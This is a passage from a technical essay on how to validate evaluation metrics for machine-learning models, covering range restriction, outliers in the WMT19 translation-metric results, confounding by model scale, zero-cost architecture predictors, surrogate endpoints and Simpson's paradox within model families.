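| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A mediocre metric tested on models that vary widely in quality can appear better than a good metric tested on models of similar quality. Differences between studies in this spread of quality also make their results for the same metric disagree. Personnel researchers have the same problem with employment tests, and *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* notes that range restriction both lowers the correlations that studies find and adds artificial variation between studies.

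The formula holds if the relation is linear with equal scatter everywhere and the researchers chose models by metric score alone. If they chose by outcome alone, the same formula applies with u as the ratio of the outcome's spreads, provided the scores are roughly normal. Neither kind of selection changes the sign of the correlation.

### Choosing models by both scores

Selecting models based on both the metric and the outcome can reverse the correlation between them. Suppose 100 models each have a high or low metric score and a high or low outcome. Thirty-five are high on both, 35 are low on both, 15 are high only on the metric, and 15 are high only on the outcome. Of the 50 models with a high metric score, 70% have a high outcome, compared with 30% of the others, and the correlation is 0.40.

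A researcher then includes only models with a high metric score, a high outcome, or both, which removes the 35 that were low on both. Of the 50 models with a high metric score, 70% still have a high outcome. But all 15 remaining models with a low metric score have a high outcome, because those with a low outcome were removed. The correlation is now −0.30.

A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and here it is membership of the panel. A panel of well-known models may have collider bias, because a model can become well known through a high benchmark score or through popularity with users, while a model with neither attracts little attention. The correlation between reward-model scores and the results of training with those reward models has also changed sign depending on the panel, though a reversal can have other causes.

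With graded scores, the effect depends on how strict the selection is. Suppose both scores are normal and standardised, and the researcher keeps the models with the highest sums. The sum has a variance of 2(1 + r), which selection shrinks by some factor k. The difference between the scores is independent of the sum, so its variance stays at 2(1 − r). The new correlation is

[k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

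Keeping the top tenth of models makes k about 0.17. A correlation of 0.5 then becomes −0.33, and one of 0.9 falls to 0.53.

### The best translation systems of 2019

In the Conference on Machine Translation's 2019 metrics contest, metrics appeared to fail on good systems. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) compares metrics with human scores for 233 systems in 18 language pairs, then recalculates the correlations for only the systems with the highest human scores in each pair. For translation from English to German, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.969 over all 22 systems, below 0.5 over the best ten, and negative over the best six or four.

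Similar declines occurred in seven of the 18 pairs. Ma and colleagues concluded that, if the human scores were sound, BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. They also noted that one very poor English–German system had helped produce the correlation of 0.969.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the same data and doubted that system quality was the cause. A weakness on good translations should have been most visible in the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human translators. The correlations fell for German–English and English–German, but they stayed level for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. They also fell for English–Kazakh, whose best systems were far from human quality.

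The top-ranked subsets were also very small, since most language pairs had only 10 to 15 systems. Mathur and colleagues therefore slid a window of four systems along each ranking, from worst to best, so that every correlation came from the same number of systems. For German–English, BLEU's correlation was +1 over the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 over the top four, although the two windows share three systems. Similar swings appeared at other quality levels and in other language pairs. Windows of eight systems gave steadier results.

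A correlation computed from four systems can swing widely by chance. If the scores are normally distributed and the true correlation is zero, every value of r between −1 and +1 is equally likely. *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a study of story-writing systems, found that most correlations fell and then recovered as the comparison narrowed from the best ten systems to the best four. The paper attributes the recovery to the remaining systems' similar quality, but with so few systems it could easily be noise.

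Range restriction accounts for much of BLEU's decline on English–German. After Mathur and colleagues excluded two systems as outliers, BLEU's correlation over the other 20 was 0.81. The top half of a normal distribution has about 0.6 times the spread of the whole, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.64 for the best ten. The observed value was under 0.5, but ten systems are too few to distinguish 0.5 from 0.64. BLEU may still be less accurate for good systems, and Mathur and colleagues said only that the contest had too few systems to settle the question.

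### Removing the outliers

Mathur and colleagues considered outliers a more serious problem than small samples. The usual way to find an outlier is to count how many standard deviations it lies from the mean, but an extreme value moves the mean and inflates the standard deviation. In a panel of six models, none can be more than 2.04 standard deviations from the mean, however bad it is.

They used medians instead. For human scores s, they calculated the median absolute deviation,

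MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

and removed every system whose score was more than 2.5 MADs from the median. The factor 1.483 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when scores are normal. For the invented models A to F, the median human rating is 49 and the MAD is 4.4. Model A is 6.5 MADs below the median, while no other model is more than 1.2 away.

The rule uses only the human scores. If it also used the metric's scores, it could remove a system of ordinary quality because the metric had misjudged it, which would discard evidence about the metric.

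Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained outliers. The table shows Pearson correlations for BLEU, ESIM and YiSi-2 before and after removing them. ESIM is a neural network trained on human ratings, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a reference translation.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
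| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |
| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |

On English–German, YiSi-2 gave the worst system a suitably low score, but its scores for the other 20 had no relation to human judgment. On English–Russian, it gave a very poor system a very high score, which made the whole correlation strongly negative. On Gujarati–English, most metrics scored the outlier too high, so removing it raised their correlations. On Lithuanian–English, the outlier did not matter much, since BLEU and ESIM scores also correlated with human judgment for the other systems.

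Outliers also hid differences between metrics. On English–German, BLEU and ESIM had similar correlations of 0.97 and 0.99, but without the outliers these fell to 0.81 and 0.93. When Mathur and colleagues repeatedly drew ten of the 22 systems at random, every metric they plotted had a correlation above 0.97 whenever the sample included the worst system. The choice of software for calculating BLEU also mattered more without the outliers. Two programs gave correlations of 0.97 and 0.92 over all 22 systems, but 0.81 and 0.42 over the remaining 20.

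### False acceptances and false rejections

Researchers cannot tell from a correlation, with or without outliers, how large a BLEU gain must be before they should believe it. Mathur and colleagues therefore examined 1,362 pairs of systems, testing whether each pair's human scores differed significantly and whether its metric scores did. A false acceptance occurs when the metric shows a significant improvement but the human scores show no significant difference or favor the other system. A false rejection occurs when the metric shows no significant difference but the human scores do.

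BLEU often disagreed with human judgments about whether two systems differed in quality. When the difference in BLEU was not significant, people still judged one system better in half of the pairs. When the difference was significant but under three points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality by the human test. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two points.

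Raising the required gain reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Accepting only real improvements would require an implausibly large gain in BLEU, while keeping all of them would mean accepting differences too small to be significant. ESIM, YiSi-1 (a version of YiSi-2 that uses a reference translation) and chrF, which matches sequences of characters, made fewer errors than BLEU, and the real differences they missed tended to be smaller.

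More than half of each metric's errors were shared by all five metrics, so a team that confirmed a BLEU gain with the other four could still be wrong.

The rate of false acceptances is probably an overestimate, because a non-significant human difference does not prove that two systems are equal. Each system typically had 1,500 to 2,500 human ratings, but their average still contains noise, which Wei and Jia point out keeps any metric from appearing perfect. Some of BLEU's apparent errors may have been real improvements that the human evaluation was too small to detect. This explanation applies less well to the false rejections, because people did find a significant difference in those pairs.

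### Metrics that disagree about good summaries

Researchers had tested summarization metrics mainly on systems from contests held in 2008 and 2009, and by 2019 the best of those systems served as baselines. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) asked whether metrics that agreed about the old summaries would also agree about better ones. He compared the metrics with each other because no human ratings of the better summaries existed.

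Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones, to produce high-scoring summaries under each of five metrics. This gave 160,523 summaries, from nearly random to the best the algorithm could find. He then kept the summaries that beat LexRank, an older automatic summarizer, on at least one metric. The table shows Kendall's τ between pairs of metrics. Like ROUGE-2, JS-2 uses two-word sequences, but it compares their frequencies. ROUGE-L uses the longest shared sequence.

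| Metrics compared | All generated summaries | Contest summaries | Better than LexRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

The metrics disagreed about good summaries, so at least some of them must have differed from human judgment on those summaries, but nobody could tell which without human ratings. A validation study on the contest summaries could not identify them either, because the metrics behaved alike on that set.

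Range restriction would also lower agreement, and Peyrard answered this objection by comparing the top group with the contest summaries. The top group covered 38% of the full score range, with 102 summaries per topic. The contest summaries covered 35%, with only 50 per topic, yet the metrics agreed well on them.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, reanalysed a sample of Peyrard's summaries and repeated the test on new summaries of nearly 11,000 news articles. They split each document's summaries into thirds of the scoring range by their average score across all the metrics. On Peyrard's summaries, the τ between BERTScore and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, was 0.57 over the full range, but 0.09 in the bottom third, 0.21 in the middle and 0.29 in the top. On the news articles, it was 0.72 overall and 0.38, 0.45 and 0.40 in the same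 thirds. Agreement was low in every third, and no worse for good summaries than for bad ones.

Peyrard's contest summaries also covered a narrow range, yet the metrics didn't disagree much on them. The selection rule used for the other summaries may explain the difference. Keeping only summaries that beat LexRank on at least one metric removes those that are poor on all of them. The same kind of selection changed the correlation from 0.40 to −0.30 in the example of 100 models. The contest summaries came from whatever systems had entered, so they hadn't been filtered this way.

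Bhandari and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their top third, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L had a τ of +0.49, compared with Peyrard's −0.19, although the summaries came from the same pool. The comparison is rough because Bhandari and colleagues averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which probably raised their figures. Peyrard was right to call for human ratings of better summaries, but his negative correlations are weak evidence that metrics fail as quality improves.

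### Whether an outlier is evidence

Mathur and colleagues recommended removing outliers before calculating Pearson's r. One objection is that a very bad system is still a real system, and a metric is right to give it a low score. Removing outliers can also hide a metric's serious errors. The Gujarati–English correlations for BLEU and ESIM rose to 0.97 and above only because the analysis no longer included a system that both metrics had overrated. Mathur and colleagues acknowledged that reporting only the correlation without outliers is not ideal in such cases.

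The rule can also remove too many systems. In French–German it discarded three of the ten, which is too many to treat as outliers. Those three may have been a group of weaker systems that a metric should score lower than the rest.

Still, one outlier is only one observation of how the metric scores bad systems. When it is included, it largely determines r, so a reader may mistake a correlation of 0.97 for evidence about all 22 systems. Reporting the correlation with and without the outlier, along with a plot of the scores, keeps the evidence without exaggerating it. A researcher who wants to claim that a metric detects bad systems should test it on several of them.

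### Starting from the decision

The right panel of comparison models depends on the decision the metric is meant to inform. The psychologist Cyril Burt, quoted in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it predicts the order of merit among the students it admitted. The examination had to separate suitable from unsuitable applicants, so the panel used to judge it should represent all applicants. A weak correlation among those admitted does not show that the examination failed.

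Developers of machine-learning models more often make the reverse mistake of validating a metric on a wide panel and then using it to choose between two similar models. For that decision, the panel should consist of pairs about as close in score as the ones developers compare. Deutsch and colleagues tested ROUGE on such pairs and considered this more principled than removing outliers, because the metric's typical use determines which pairs count. In one dataset, BERTScore's τ with human ratings was 0.77 over all pairs of systems but 0.42 over the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. The second figure is the relevant one for a researcher reporting a small improvement, although it comes from few pairs.

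A wide panel is right for other purposes. A company that wants to screen out defective models before paying for human evaluation needs a panel with many defective models, and should measure what share of them the metric catches. Someone compiling a public leaderboard needs a panel as varied as the models that will appear on it. In both cases, they should choose models by a rule that doesn't depend on the models' scores, such as including every model released in a given year. Even then, a panel with many models from one family provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

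Researchers can make a result useful for several decisions by reporting the size of the metric's prediction errors as well as the correlation. Suppose r is 0.9 and the human ratings of the models in the panel have a standard deviation of 10 points. The scatter around the regression line is then 10 × √(1 − 0.81), or 4.4 points per model. For the difference between two models, it is √2 times as large, or 6.2 points. If the errors are normal, the metric ranks two models correctly about 95% of the time when it predicts a 10-point difference, but only about 63% of the time when it predicts a two-point difference.

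## Model scale as a common cause

Giving a language model more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or training it on more text raises its scores on almost every test. Both require more compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. Newer models also tend to score higher, because they usually combine more compute with better training methods. In a panel that mixes small, old models with large, new ones, size, compute and release date therefore confound the correlation between almost any two tests.

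The correlation that scale alone produces between two tests depends on how much the models differ in scale. Suppose each of two scores is the sum of a model's scale and an unrelated part with a standard deviation of one unit. If scale has a standard deviation of v units across the panel, the correlation between the scores is

r = v²/(1 + v²)

When v is 3, r is 0.90. When v is 1, r is 0.50, and among models of equal scale it is zero.

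Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results, calculated rank correlations between every pair in a set of benchmarks (it gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17). The median correlation was 0.73. It also compared pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, with pairs from different categories. The medians for the two groups were 0.68 and 0.79. The text is inconsistent about which is which, but whether two benchmarks shared a category evidently made little difference.

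Epoch AI warns that compute and release date strongly affect these correlations. One of its examples is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR's results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those on other tests. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, which makes their correlations very uncertain.

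### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely the metric and the outcome agree once scale has been adjusted for. Let a be the correlation between metric and outcome, b the correlation between metric and scale, and c the correlation between outcome and scale, with all three variables measured in standard deviations. The best straight-line prediction of the metric is b times scale, which leaves a remainder with a variance of 1 − b². The remainder of the outcome has a variance of 1 − c². The covariance of the two remainders is a − bc, so their correlation is

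partial correlation = (a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

Suppose a metric correlates with human ratings at 0.90 and with scale at 0.95, and the ratings correlate with scale at 0.93. Scale alone would produce a correlation of 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88, between the metric and the ratings. Their partial correlation, controlling for scale, is 0.0165/0.1148, or about 0.14.

This result is sensitive to small changes in the metric's correlation with the ratings. If that correlation were 0.92, the partial correlation would be 0.32, and if it were 0.88, the partial correlation would be −0.03. Fisher's formula also applies to partial correlations, with n − 4 in place of n − 3 when there is one adjusting variable. For 20 models and a partial correlation of 0.14, the 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.56. Such a study does not show whether the metric adds any information about the ratings beyond scale.

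A simpler test is whether the metric predicts the outcome better than parameter count or compute does. In this example it does not, because scale correlates with the ratings at 0.93 and the metric at 0.90.

### Parameter count as a rival predictor

Researchers in neural architecture search have made this comparison many times. Their programs search thousands of candidate network designs, or architectures, for good ones. Training every candidate would take too much computation, so from 2020 researchers proposed "zero-cost" predictors, which score an untrained network in seconds, usually from one small batch of data. A validation study correlates these scores with the networks' accuracy after training. The number of parameters and the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the network needs to process one input are alternative predictors that take even less computation.

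*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) tested eight zero-cost predictors on five collections of architectures. Six came from pruning methods, which estimate how much each parameter matters in order to delete the least important ones. None of these six ranked architectures better than parameter count or FLOPs did. Ning and colleagues asked researchers to include both as standard baselines in future studies.

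*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) compared six predictors with the two baselines on 12 datasets. FLOPs had the best average rank of the eight methods, at 4.0, and the worst average was 5.5. Random ranks would average 4.5, so no method was reliably good. The table shows Spearman correlations with accuracy for one set of 1,000 architectures trained on ordinary photographs (CIFAR-100), the same photographs projected onto a hemisphere, and random images with artificial labels.

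| Predictor | Photographs | Projected photographs | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| synflow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| jacob_cov | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| snip | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| FLOPs | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

On the photographs, larger networks were more accurate and every predictor looked useful. On the projected photographs, size had no relation to accuracy, and the predictors lost most or all of their usefulness. This would be expected if they had mainly been measuring size. Ning and colleagues also proved that synflow's score rises with the number of parameters, which supports this explanation for synflow. Alternatively, the networks' accuracies on the projected photographs may have been too noisy for anything to predict.

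A predictor that performs worse than parameter count can still contain information that parameter count lacks. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 predictors, including the baselines parameter count and FLOPs, on 28 tasks. FLOPs was among the two best on average. The pruning-based predictors snip and grasp did well on NAS-Bench-201, a widely used set of 15,625 architectures, but on average did worse than both baselines elsewhere. Yet giving all 13 scores to a program that learns to predict accuracy improved the rank correlation of its predictions by up to 42%.

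Newer predictors beat parameter count on NAS-Bench-201. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 earlier methods under one protocol, rerunning most of them, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 for parameter count and 0.89 for the predictor MeCo. They conclude that no single predictor robustly beats parameter count both when architectures differ in structure and when they differ only in size. Their results favor MeCo more than this conclusion suggests, since it also beat parameter count by 0.89 to 0.82 on a collection of networks that differ only in width. But the correlation for every earlier method dropped sharply on at least one of the four collections they tested. Progress has been slower for language models, where *ZeroLM* (2025) found that most zero-cost predictors could not beat parameter count, although a few did.

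MeCo correlated more strongly with accuracy than parameter count did, but it did not select better networks. When Yang and colleagues used each method to pick one network from samples of 3,000, MeCo's picks were less accurate on average than parameter count's on all three image datasets (69.4% against 70.7% on CIFAR-100). Two other predictors with higher correlations than parameter count, ZiCo and SWAP, selected networks with the same average accuracy as parameter count. A search has to choose among the best networks, where range restriction weakens correlations. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found that every predictor it compared correlated much less with accuracy among high-accuracy networks.

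### Training settings as common causes

Scale is one of many choices that can affect both a metric and an outcome. Researchers have proposed many measures, calculated without held-out data, that are meant to predict a network's generalisation gap, the difference between its error on new data and its error on its training data. Most papers tested their measure on a few models that differed in one or two training settings. If a setting changes both the measure and the gap, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

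In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on a much larger set of models. They trained a network with every combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, which gave 2,187 models. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss. Otherwise some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the loss itself would have predicted the generalization gap.

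The study first calculated Kendall's τ over all the models. It then held six settings fixed and calculated τ within each group of three models that differed only in the seventh. It averaged these values for each setting and then over the seven settings. A hypothetical measure that reveals only a network's depth had a τ of 0.36 over all the models, which is respectable by the standards of the field, but its average within groups was only 0.11 because it could not predict the effect of the other six settings.

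Several well-known measures did badly. One is the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. In theory, a high value should go with a large gap, but the measure's overall τ was −0.54, so high values went with small gaps. Most of its predictive power came from its correlation with depth. A measure of sharpness did best. It is based on the smallest change to the network's weights that raises its training error to 10%. Its τ was 0.48 overall and 0.52 within groups, so the training settings cannot explain its success the way depth explains the hypothetical measure's.

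Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected that averaging over settings can hide complete failures (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They argued that a measure supporting a theory of why networks generalise should work in every setting the theory covers. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three, and trained ten networks with each configuration. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure wrongly predicted which network would have the larger generalisation gap. They discarded pairs whose gaps were too similar to tell apart, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

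Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time on at least one pair of configurations. Most correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but all had trouble with depth and width. Judging a measure by its worst result is strict, since a larger set of comparisons gives it more chances to fail, and a developer might be content with a metric that works in nine settings out of ten. The researchers therefore also reported each measure's error at the 90th percentile, where some did well. The two studies also used different networks (most of the earlier ones used dropout, which randomly disables units during training, and the later ones did not), so the scoring rule may not be the only reason they disagree about particular measures. The problem persists, and *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

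### A counting test and METR's time horizon

A recent claim about language models has undergone more of these checks than most. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) proposed that long tasks require a model to maintain a running summary that every step contributes to and that no single word in the text records. Its metric is the longest string of identical items, such as repeated letters, that a model can usually count exactly. Among 205 models, the median was 50 items and the maximum was 627.

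This counting capacity had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with METR's time horizon across the 24 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. After adjustment for the index, the correlation was 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87. Without the six Anthropic models, it was 0.65. Two other benchmarks had similar raw correlations with counting, but the same adjustment reduced Balrog's from 0.87 to 0.07 and WeirdML's from 0.80 to 0.30. The adjusted figure for Balrog comes from only 13 models, and Fisher's formula gives it an interval of about −0.53 to 0.62, so a moderate correlation may remain.

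Dai and Fan compared counting with 66 benchmarks, and the strongest of 66 correlations will look impressive even if all of them are due to chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. The p-value for METR's adjusted correlation was 0.00005 before the correction and below 0.004 after it, so the correlation is unlikely to be a product of testing many benchmarks.

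It is less clear that counting helps predict the time horizon. In the scores that Dai and Fan list, the capabilities index, which is the obvious baseline, has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the horizon, compared with 0.83 for counting. Counting could still improve a prediction that also uses the index. To test this, they fitted a regression to the models of all developers but one, predicted the horizons of the remaining developer's models, and repeated this for each developer. Adding counting to the index raised the share of variance explained from 0.81 to 0.90. When they resampled the models, however, the estimated gain was 0.06, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

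Adjusting for parameter count was not possible, because the developers of most models in METR's set do not disclose it. Model size therefore remains a possible common cause, since counting capacity correlated with parameter count at 0.69 over the 103 models of known size. The relationship between counting capacity and time horizon also looks weaker across successive versions of one product than across the whole panel. Over four releases of Claude Opus, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. Later versions of Opus count much less well, but METR's leaderboard did not include them.

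### The limits of adjustment

Adjusting for model scale removes only the confounding that the recorded measure of scale captures. Suppose a metric and an outcome are related only through scale, and their correlations with true scale are 0.95 and 0.93. They will then correlate at 0.88, and adjusting for true scale reduces this to zero. If the recorded measure of scale has a reliability of 0.8, its correlations with the metric and the outcome fall to 0.85 and 0.83. Adjusting for the recorded measure therefore leaves a partial correlation of 0.60, all of it due to scale.

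The scale of a language model is hard to measure well. Parameter count leaves out the amount of training text, and compute leaves out improvements in method. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Dai and Fan had both the total parameter count and the number used per word for 53 models. Among these, counting capacity correlated at 0.65 with the total but at only 0.16 with the number used per word. Adjusting for the latter alone would have left most of the confounding in place.

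Adjusting for a capability index avoids some of these problems but can remove a real effect. Suppose a metric measures the quality of a model's training data, and better data improves general ability, which in turn improves human ratings. If data quality correlates with ability at 0.8 and ability with ratings at 0.9, and there is no other connection, data quality correlates with ratings at 0.72. Adjusting for ability reduces this correlation to zero, even though improving the data would raise the ratings. The same three correlations would arise if ability were a common cause of the metric and the ratings, so a researcher needs an experiment, or knowledge of how the models were made, to determine which case applies.

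An index used as a control may also contain the outcome. Epoch AI notes that every benchmark in its comparison is also an input to its index, apparently including METR's time horizon. Adjusting for such an index removes part of the outcome and tends to make the partial correlation too low, though probably not by much when the index combines dozens of benchmarks.

The right adjustment depends on the claim. Someone who says that a metric measures an ability distinct from general capability should adjust for capability, as the paper *Safetywashing* did for safety benchmarks. Someone who only wants to forecast an outcome should test whether the metric improves forecasts that already use size and date. Where possible, comparing models with the same size and training budget is better than either, because it doesn't depend on a formula to remove the effect of scale.

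### Prediction and intervention

Parameter count is an example of a metric that predicts an outcome but makes a poor target. Larger models tend to be better, but adding parameters that the network never uses raises the count without changing the model's answers.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a less obvious example, the support vector machine, an older method that sorts examples into two classes with a flat boundary. Among the boundaries that separate the training examples by a required score, the method picks the one with the smallest weights. Small weights indicate that even the nearest examples lie far from the boundary, and theory gives an upper limit on the expected error that falls as the weights get smaller. But only the sign of the score determines the class, so halving every weight after training makes the metric look twice as good without changing any classification. The size of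 the weights is informative only when the usual training procedure produces it.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, because measuring survival takes years. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate should let researchers test whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome. His central condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, so that among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on which treatment they received. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome among untreated patients does not establish this.

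The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, showed that a surrogate can be badly misleading. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, and doctors prescribed them widely. In the trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

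The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen because the treatment also does harm by another route, because a common cause produced the original correlation, or because the treatment improves the surrogate mainly in cases where it has little bearing on the outcome. For example, suppose a metric is unrelated to human ratings for 80% of prompts but tracks them closely for the other 20%. Training that raises the metric by three points on the 80% and lowers it by two on the 20% increases its average by two points, while the average rating falls.

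For a machine-learning metric, the treatment is whatever a developer does to raise the score, such as selecting outputs by it or training on tasks that resemble the test. Prentice's condition would require models whose scores were raised this way to be as good as other models with the same score. If they are worse, part of the gain in score does not reflect a gain in quality. The condition is hard to confirm because a study with few models may lack the power to detect a difference. The comparison can also mislead because the models that reached the same score without special training may differ in size or age.

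Medical statisticians have therefore developed another approach, which treats each of many trials as a data point and correlates the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome. A developer can do the same by making many separate changes to a base model, recording how much each one moves the metric and the outcome, and correlating the two sets of differences. Dziugaite and colleagues' comparisons of configurations that differ in one setting come close to this design. If none of the changes alters the model's scale, scale cannot confound the result. The evidence covers only the kinds of change the developer tried, so a metric that predicts the outcome of changes to the training data may still fail when a model is trained directly to raise it.

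## Models from the same family are not separate evidence

Model family is another factor that affects both the metric and the outcome. Models in a family share a developer, base model, training data or recipe, so anything unusual about the family affects all of them. For example, text metrics misjudge rule-based translation systems as a group, and a reward model may work better for models that share its lineage. If a panel of thirty models consists of six families of five, a peculiarity of one family appears in five models and looks like five separate pieces of evidence.

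### How much siblings add

The design effect is the factor by which such dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. For the slope of a line through the metric and outcome scores, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ

where m is the number of models in each family. Here ρₓ is the correlation between the metric scores of two models from the same family, and ρₑ is the correlation between their errors, which are their distances from the true line.

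The formula comes from the difference between the fitted and true slopes, which is Σxe/Σx², where x is a model's metric score relative to the mean and e is its error. If the errors are independent, the variance of Σxe is n times the variance of x times the variance of e. Within a family, the product of two models' x values averages ρₓ times the variance of x, and the product of their errors averages ρₑ times the variance of e. Since each model has m − 1 siblings, the variance of Σxe is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρₑ.

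With five models per family and both correlations at 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.49, or 2.96, so thirty models provide about as much information as ten independent ones. If r is 0.6, Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.79 for thirty models, but −0.05 to 0.89 for ten. Ignoring the families raises a significance test's false positive rate from 5% to about 25%. Adding more models from the same six families barely helps, because they can never provide more information than 6/0.49, or about 12, independent models.

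The penalty disappears if either correlation is zero. If every family covers the same range of metric scores, ρₓ is −1/(m − 1) and the design effect is 1 − ρₑ. The errors that models in a family share then cancel out, which makes the slope more precise than it would be with unrelated models.

### When the trend reverses inside families

Families can also give a correlation the wrong sign for some uses. Suppose three families have three models each, with these scores.

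| Family | Metric scores | Human ratings, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 30, 25, 20 |
| 2 | 40, 50, 60 | 55, 50, 45 |
| 3 | 70, 80, 90 | 80, 75, 70 |

Within each family, a higher metric score goes with a lower rating, and r is −1. Across all nine models, r is +0.87, because the families with high metric scores also have high ratings. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The metric correctly orders all 27 pairs of models from different families and wrongly orders all nine pairs from the same family. It would help a customer choose between developers, but a developer using it to choose among its own models would always pick the worst one.

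### The contest on predicting generalisation

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found such a reversal in real data. They studied about 150 image classifiers released for a 2020 contest at the NeurIPS conference, which asked entrants for a measure that predicts how well a neural network generalises. The classifiers covered two tasks, and Martin and Mahoney divided them into ten subgroups, six for the first task and four for the second. All networks in a subgroup had the same number of layers and differed mainly in training settings such as batch size and dropout, so each subgroup serves as a family here.

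One metric measures the scale of a network's weights by averaging the logarithms of the layers' stretch factors. It is a version of the product that Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested, and theory again predicts that better networks have smaller values. The other metric, Alpha, measures the shape of the weights. A layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and numbers called eigenvalues record these amounts. In well-trained networks, the frequency of large eigenvalues λ falls roughly as λ to the power −α. Alpha is the average α over the layers. A rival theory that Martin and Mahoney had developed predicts that better networks have a smaller Alpha.

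In the first task, the scale metric rose with test accuracy both within subgroups and across all the networks, contrary to theory. Alpha fell as test accuracy rose in both comparisons, as its theory predicts. In the second task, the trends across all the networks were the opposite of those within subgroups. The table gives Kendall's τ with test accuracy for the second task.

| Subgroup | Layers | Scale metric | Alpha |
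|---|---|---|---|
| 2xx | 13 | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| 6xx | 7 | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 9xx | 10 | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10xx | 10 | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| Direction of pooled trend | | negative | positive |

A researcher would have concluded that the theory of scale was right and the theory of shape was wrong after pooling the second task's networks, but the opposite after looking within the subgroups.

Martin and Mahoney infer that shape metrics capture the effect of training settings, while scale metrics capture large changes such as depth. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, because Alpha had the predicted sign in all ten subgroups. But they introduced Alpha as a quality metric after a preliminary analysis of these same networks, so it needs testing on other networks. The second claim is weaker because it rests on the pooled trend over four subgroups with only three different depths, and the pooled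 trend in the first task had the opposite sign.

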